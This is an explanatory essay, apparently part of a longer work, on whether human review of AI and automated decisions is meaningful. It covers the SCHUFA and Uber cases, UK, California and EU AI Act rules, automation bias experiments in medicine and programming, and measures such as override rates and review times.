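Carla may never see the data behind a recommendation, only a score that another company has calculated. The EU's Court of Justice considered this situation in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

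The court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If calculating the score had counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

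Under the ruling, the agency can't use the presence of someone like Carla at the end of the process as a defense if the score has already settled the decision. But the ruling gives no detailed test of what she would have to do for her review to count, and the pattern of refusals doesn't provide one either. If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may have followed the score blindly, or they may have examined every file and found that the score was usually right.

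In an easier case from September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority examined an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement in the rejection, and applied Article 22 to both the supplier and the credit agency whose score the supplier had used.

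### The review team in Kraków

Drivers sued the ride-hailing company Uber for information about how it had decided to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that a team in Kraków, Poland, investigated each case by hand after software flagged possible fraud.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned a lower court on this point, according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before deactivating them. The summary adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

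The court therefore wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done, not just a description of their job. This is a sensible test of claimed human involvement, because the company controls the records and the driver can't see what happens in the Kraków office. The test could be unfair to a careful team that kept poor notes, but the company could have required better ones.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the drivers' complaint, reports in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, considers the fine disproportionate and will appeal.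 Uber points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number may matter for the size of the fine, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed those cases.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful and which do not, so a future government could loosen the test without a new act.

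The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers must take an active part, weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, and consider all the available data along with other factors. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

Human involvement matters less in British law than in EU law, because the act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. A loan applicant might prefer this to a token human review before the decision, because the bank must disclose that a machine decided. But a person who intervenes afterwards can also review the decision carelessly.

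California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

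If Carla does all three, the bank's software falls outside these rules. The bank then doesn't have to notify applicants before using it, or offer them the opt-out that the rules often require. Earlier drafts of the rules also covered software that substantially facilitated a human's decision, which would have made her involvement much less valuable to the bank.

The three standards are similar, as the table shows.

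| Requirement | EU guidelines | British guidance | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can go against the recommendation | Can make or change the decision |
| Competence | Competent to change it | Competent to go against it | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | All available data and other factors | The output and other relevant information |
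| Actual consideration | Has actual influence on the result | Weighs up and interprets the recommendation | Reviews and analyzes the information |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include many that assess job applicants, students and borrowers. Having a human take part doesn't release a company from its duties under the Act.

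Most of Article 14 concerns the company that develops the system, which must design it so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Laws rarely acknowledge that a competent person with full authority may still follow the machine. But an overseer can be aware of this tendency without resisting it. A developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a warning in the manual, and Carla could read the warning, agree with it and still accept every recommendation. Experiments are needed to find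 out whether such warnings help.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate verification matters most because if both people start from the machine's answer, they can make the same mistake for the same reason, and the second check adds little.

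Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it. According to the National Law Review, it will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, someone in Carla's position in the EU works mainly under Article 22.

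### What a bank can prove on paper

Most of these requirements concern whether Carla could have changed the decision. She needs authority, competence and information to exercise judgment, but she can have all three without exercising it. Only the requirement of actual consideration can't be met without exercising judgment. That requirement resembles the first part of the counterfactual test, which is whether a different judgment would have changed the result.

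Effort plays a small part in these standards. None of them sets a minimum review time, and AEPD's calculation only rules out reviews that would have to be impossibly fast.

The definitions of meaningful involvement largely leave out accountability. Carla doesn't have to sign her name or defend the refusal to the applicant. The duties fall on the bank, which has to answer to the regulator.

The bank can document nearly everything without changing how she works. A line in her job description gives her authority, a certificate shows competence, a login gives her access to the files, and a staffing plan shows she has enough time. She can even record actual consideration by ticking a box to say she considered all the relevant information. These documents are still useful, mainly because a bank that can't produce them probably has no real oversight.

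Records of particular cases are harder to produce without doing the work. Suppose Carla writes that the score counted a debt the applicant had already repaid, that she confirmed the repayment with the other lender, and that she therefore approved the loan. Another employee can check each step. The Amsterdam court had no records like this from Kraków. Agreement with the AI is harder to document, as it was with Ben's second draft.

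The legal standards also barely address motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory by Sterz and colleagues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. The standards in the table cover power and knowledge. AEPD comes closest to covering the other two when it asks about pressure from the employer and about diligence.

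Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and had heard that university rules required a human check. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were willing to do the job, at least at first, but someone who does it every day for a year may not be.

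### The first 100 patients

A pilot program in Utah reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

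For the first 100 patients, the physician has the authority and presumably the competence to stop a bad prescription. But the reported thresholds are numbers of patients, so they don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the physician catches. Suppose the AI chooses wrongly for 3 percent of patients. After 100 reviews, a physician who notices every mistake has a 95 percent chance of having found at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A physician who notices only one mistake in five has a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰), and so will probably report no mistakes.

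After the 100th patient, the physician reviews prescriptions only once patients have received them, and so can correct mistakes but not prevent them. This is monitoring, and under the European guidelines it would not make the original decision a human one. Utah doesn't claim that it does, since the purpose of the pilot is to let the AI prescribe.

The program also limits the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm. Reducing review in stages is reasonable if the early stages show how well the AI performs, but 100 approvals are evidence of this only if the physician would have noticed errors.

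### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the physician who approves a bad prescription. Madeleine Clare Elish describes this kind of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

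One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on the light and cut back the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed them. They had the authority to act and had trained for the job, but the information they got from the control room was wrong.

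The human in a crumple zone is sometimes partly to blame, as the safety driver was when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The driver, the only person assigned to monitor the car, was looking at a phone at the time and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticized Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

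A rule that requires only a signature can lead to the same outcome. It adds someone to blame but doesn't make mistakes more likely to be found, and may make them less likely to be found if the system's developers become less careful because they expect the reviewer to catch errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control would rule out this arrangement, since the signer's reasons have no effect on what the system does.

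Article 22 partly avoids this problem because its penalties fall on companies. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the staff in Kraków. But an employer can still discipline or dismiss the employee whose name is on the file, and a professional such as a physician may also have to answer to a licensing board.

If Carla must sign refusals based on a secret score, she can't explain to an applicant why the score is low, because the agency hasn't told the bank, and she can't correct the score. She can fairly be held responsible only if the bank gives her the reasons behind the score, time to check them and permission to disagree. If it can't, responsibility should stay with the bank and the agency.

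## Automation bias: when people review without judging

Even if the bank gave Carla the reasons behind the score, half an hour for each file and permission to disagree, she might still sign a wrong refusal, because seeing a recommendation affects what she looks for in the file and how hard she looks. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s. They began with pilots and cockpit computers, and most recent experiments involve AI.

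### Commission and omission

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, Carla refuses an applicant because the system recommends it, although the file shows that the applicant has repaid the debt. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the bank's software usually warns about forged payslips, Carla may stop checking payslips that have no warning.

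In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The other half had only the instruments, and they performed better. The students with the computer had the instruments too but made worse use of them. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated the difference in performance as a warning about cockpit design.

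People can follow wrong advice in several ways when the right information is available. They may not check it. They may check it, notice the conflict and decide that the computer is probably right. Or they may look at it without taking it in. A log can show whether Carla opened an applicant's bank statement, but not whether she took it in.

Her own memory may not be reliable evidence either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerized aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember expected signals as having appeared when they had not.

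In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe a related problem, complacency, as monitoring a machine too little, which happens mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. An operator who stops watching a gauge while answering the radio is complacent, whereas one who sees that the gauge contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias. The two overlap, since both depend on attention and either can cause an error of omission, but they may need different remedies. Giving Carla fewer files could make her less complacent, yet it won't help much if she believes the system is more reliable than she is.

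People also defer to other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. So if Carla's manager reviews her decision after seeing her signature, the manager may defer to her as much as she deferred to the software.

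### Faulty advice and trained physicians

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, the awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act asks for is weak protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

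Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with ordinary recommendations averaged 84.9 percent and those with the faulty ones averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. These figures include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

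Participants did not have to look at the AI's advice, but about 70 percent in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out, so it doesn't show that training is useless. It also can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none, because it had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI.

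### From wrong suggestions to missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 percent correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 25 percent and very experienced radiologists 46 percent.

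The effects would probably be smaller in a clinic, because the researchers had made up the suggestions, nearly a third of those in the main test were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. Experience was also a better defense in a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 63 percent of the time without AI and 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60 and 47 percent, and for very experienced readers the figure did not change. However, each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

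Those experiments mostly concern errors of commission. To study omission, Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the test contained 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they worked with the AI. They also spent less time looking at these images, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that there was little to find.

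AI can still make screening better overall. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Sánchez reports, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. A little arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Suppose that a mark from the AI raises the chance of finding a cancer by 10 percentage points, and that a missing mark lowers it by 32 points, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers, radiologists find more cancers with it than without it whenever

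10 × (1 − *m*) > 32 × *m*,

which is true if *m* is below about 24 percent. A hospital could therefore gain from the AI while its radiologists became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. That is good for most patients, but it means that the radiologists are not providing the oversight that a regulator might think they are.

Showing people the reasons for a suggestion sometimes reduces automation bias. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms. When the researchers had made the AI's suggestion conflict with the image, automation bias occurred in 36 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent when a visual overlay explained the suggestion. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't help consistently and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

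### When disagreeing takes more work

People may accept bad advice because checking is tiring. An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether making them work harder would help. The 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

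Having to supply the right figure made people less willing to object, but not clearly better at knowing when to object. They accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who did not have to supply it (68 percent against 66 percent, a difference that disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis).

This could be worse for oversight than it appears from the accuracy scores. In the experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who objects less would score higher overall, because most figures would be correct, but would still let more of the mistakes through.

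Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no consistent difference to their accuracy. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Skeptical participants caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

A lack of knowledge limited all participants. They caught 82 percent of the figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31 percent of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

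### Active without reasoning

A reviewer can also be busy without judging anything. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users described prompting, approving commands and asking for repairs without reasoning about the content, and checking only whether the final result worked. One user said a long exchange could consist mostly of replies like "this did not work, fix this". Some knew they were doing this and thought the task didn't deserve more thought. Others noticed only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

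No single behavior marked good oversight. A short prompt might come from someone who wasn't thinking or from someone who knew exactly what to ask for, and a long exchange might be careful or mindless.

The researchers then observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent on short tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers knew that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. On 34 of the other 43 tasks, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

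Laziness doesn't explain this well. The table shows how far the programmers got on the 71 tasks.

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects by other routes, such as reading through the code.)

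The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A programmer could run the supplied example again or ask the agent to check its own work, and would probably learn nothing. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. That test takes a few seconds to run, but the programmer has to think of it. In five other tasks, programmers had evidence of the defect on the screen and did not see what it meant.

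Programmers who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not, and were not typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good oversight from bad. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effort of evaluating may be easier to see in pauses than in activity. Pauses are not always spent evaluating, however, as one interviewed user scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

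Programmers seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people stop looking closely, though the second figure comes from only six people and may not hold up.

### Experts doing their own work

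There is a serious objection to much of this research, which is that the participants often had no reason to care. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine had used crowd workers, who earn money by finishing tasks quickly, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had used experts, but on tasks unlike their usual work. Where experts did a realistic version of their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker, and all four of the studies that found none were of this kind. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

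Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in the other studies. If so, the bonus in the emissions experiment should have helped. It didn't, but it was only 75 pence and most people could not expect to win it. A lack of knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Experts working in their own field have both more knowledge and more at stake, and the survey can't separate the two.

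Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some physicians received a chatbot's report on a patient and others did not. The researchers could tell the two groups' notes apart little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the AI's assessments. But the comparison pooled all the notes, so it does not show what physicians did when a report was wrong.

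Experts are probably less prone to automation bias than crowd workers, but they are not immune. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were reading mammograms, which is their job, and still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

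Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, according to Ziadeh and Knoche, and Carla's task is also a prediction. A radiologist can look again at the spot an AI has marked, but Carla has to judge whether someone will repay a loan over the next five years, and nothing in the file can show whether they will. Even an excellent loan officer may find it hard to say that the system is wrong.

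Expertise can also fade if people stop using it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, and something else may have changed in that time.

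### Forming a view first

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to decide before seeing the system's recommendation. Carla would read the file and record "approve" or "refuse" with her main reason before seeing the system's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on the recommendation when they saw it first, and in which people used the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed their own hypothesis first.

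Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. Recording an answer first did not increase the time the work took.

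This remedy therefore seems to change the order of the work more than the amount, adding effort mainly for a reviewer who would otherwise have skipped the file. It also has her form an independent view before she sees the recommendation, which is hard to do afterward. It is less certain whether this improves decisions. Sánchez lists forming a diagnosis before consulting the AI among proposals whose effect on diagnosis nobody has yet evaluated.

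It is harder to apply to generated text, because Ben can't write his own 2,000-word report each time before reading the model's. But he caught the mistake about the pipes because he already knew that the meters had changed. Before opening the draft, he could instead write down the two or three things a correct report must say, which would give him most of the same protection.

### Slowing reviewers down

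A bank could instead make Carla wait, perhaps by disabling the "approve" button for two minutes. Some evidence suggests that more time helps. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had little time to decide. In their own experiment, participants who spent longer wrongly accepted fewer suggestions once the analysis controlled for other differences, although the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

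Giving people enough time is also different from forcing them to wait. The programmers who fixed silent defects took nearly twice as long, but they spent part of that time making the repairs, and nobody had made them wait. If a screen were locked for an extra two minutes, reviewers might read the file or check their phones.

Readers can also spend extra time on what the AI has marked, which doesn't help them find a cancer it has missed. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the eye-tracking study spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

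*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, comes closest to a direct test. It compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. Some of the 199 participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the recommendation, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong recommendations, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation right away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The main comparison groups the designs together, so it doesn't show that waiting works by itself. The participants who waited also did so before they saw the recommendation, when they could still use the time to think about the problem, while Carla's locked button would make people wait after they had seen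 the answer.

A forced delay improves judgment only if the person uses the extra time to examine the case, and the delay does not ensure that they will.

### Asking for written reasons

Many organizations require a written reason when an employee overrules the software, but not when the employee agrees with it. This may discourage disagreement. In the experiment on emissions figures, people disagreed less when disagreeing took more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would do the same if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation, but leave the question open. A fairer rule would require Carla to give a reason in both cases.

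The closest evidence on whether having to give reasons would make her judge better comes from research on accountability, since giving reasons is one way of being accountable. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the instruction made no difference to the professional pilots because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

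The trial of physicians in Pakistan also suggests that having to give reasons may not protect people from faulty advice. Graders scored the physicians partly on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, so the physicians had to set out their reasoning, but the faulty advice still misled them. The trial did not compare them with physicians who gave no reasons, so they might have done even worse without this requirement. But a person who has accepted a wrong diagnosis can usually find something in the case that supports it, and the participants in Wu's experiment even explained choices they had never made.

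Written reasons clearly add effort, but nobody has shown that they improve a reviewer's judgment of AI advice. They may still be worth having because they let someone else question the decision later, even if writing them did not change the reviewer's mind. Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with reasons other than the fact that the AI gave it.

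### When extra effort helps

These results suggest that added effort improves oversight only when it gives the reviewer a view that doesn't depend on the machine. The best support comes from the programmers, who worked in two rounds and saw their results after the first. In both rounds they did extra checking on about 92 percent of the tasks with silent defects, but they fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. More of them recognized the defect in the second round, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

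The rule needs two qualifications. The first is that an independent view is useful only if the reviewer knows the subject well enough. A beginner can form an independent opinion of a program and be wrong, as can someone who judges an emissions figure without knowing the counting rules.

Help can also come without added effort or much independence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Some physicians also saw how accurate the model had been in earlier tests and, for each case, a green, yellow or red rating that combined the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice.

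The lights may have shown the physicians where to think harder, or the physicians may have obeyed the lights as they would otherwise have obeyed the advice. We can't tell which from their scores. If they obeyed, the improvement came from better advice and would vanish whenever all the models made the same mistake.

The source of the evidence therefore matters more than the amount of work. Carla can work hard for twenty minutes rereading the system's explanation of a refusal and still have nothing that could contradict it. She would have such evidence if she spent five minutes calling the other lender and learned that the applicant repaid the debt in March.

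## Which measures show that oversight is real

Carla's bank can't observe how its loan officers think, so it has to rely on things it can measure to judge whether they would catch a wrong refusal. It could look at how long they spend on each file, how often they change the AI system's recommendation, or how good their written reasons are. It could also run a seeded-error test, placing known mistakes among real cases and counting how many a reviewer catches. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

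### A thousand loan recommendations

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 AI recommendations to approve or refuse a loan. Fifty are wrong, meaning the opposite decision was right given the facts available to the bank. Reviewer A spends 6 minutes on each file and changes 60 recommendations, 5 of which were wrong. Reviewer B spends 90 seconds on each file and changes 45, 35 of which were wrong. Each change corrects an error if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was correct.

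| | AI alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | None | 100 hours | 25 hours |
| Recommendations changed | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| Errors remaining | 50 | 100 | 25 |

A doubles the number of errors and B halves it, but a manager who saw only the first two rows would probably prefer A, who works four times as long and disagrees with the machine more often. Picking 60 files at random would find 3 wrong recommendations on average, so A's 5 are hardly better than chance.

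The reviewers differ in how well they can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. B changes 70 percent of the wrong ones and about 1 percent of the correct ones. For A, the figures are 10 percent and about 6 percent. If *c* is the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer changes, *f* the share of correct ones, and *e* the AI's error rate, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

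If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer will change more wrong recommendations than correct ones only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change any given wrong one as any given correct one. Reviewer B is about 66 times as likely, and reviewer A is less than twice as likely.

This count weights all errors equally. If A's five corrections had prevented very large losses, the bank might still prefer A, though the people A wrongly refused would not.

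### Override rates

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that a reviewer changes. It is 6 percent for A and 4.5 percent for B. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing this rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. The comparison works for extreme cases. A loan officer who accepts all 1,000 recommendations has missed all 50 errors, whatever the reason. But the override rates of A and B are both close to the AI's 5 percent error rate, so the comparison would raise no concern about either.

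A low override rate can also have innocent causes. Sánchez mentions an accurate system, easy cases and a workflow that leaves no opportunity to disagree. A high rate may only mean that people are tired of alerts. For example, a widely used program warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have had an override rate of 100 percent and been right about 88 percent of the time without using any judgment.

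Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether a person disagrees less over time or as the work gets more complex, since this may mean the person is deferring more, not that the AI system has improved. It also warns of Goodhart's law, by which measures tend to become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for them. If the bank demanded an override rate of 5 percent, a loan officer could reverse every twentieth recommendation without opening a file. That would leave about 95 errors, a very poor result but still slightly better than A's.

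*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such figures with a close reading of individual cases.

### Review time as a floor

A very short review time can show that a reviewer didn't judge at all, though A's 6 minutes per file don't show that A judged well. In the best-known example, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked whether each test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When it wasn't, doctors signed the denials in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

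A low average review time leaves room for only a few careful reviews. If the average is *m* seconds, the share of cases that took at least *t* seconds can't be more than *m*/*t*. With an average of 1.2 seconds, at most 1 request in 100 can have received two minutes of attention, and only if the doctors spent no time on the other 99. Total time would not reveal this, because 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each add up to 100 hours, the same time Reviewer A spent on 1,000 loans.

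Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna (2025) also denies that its decisions on the patients' benefits violated federal law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

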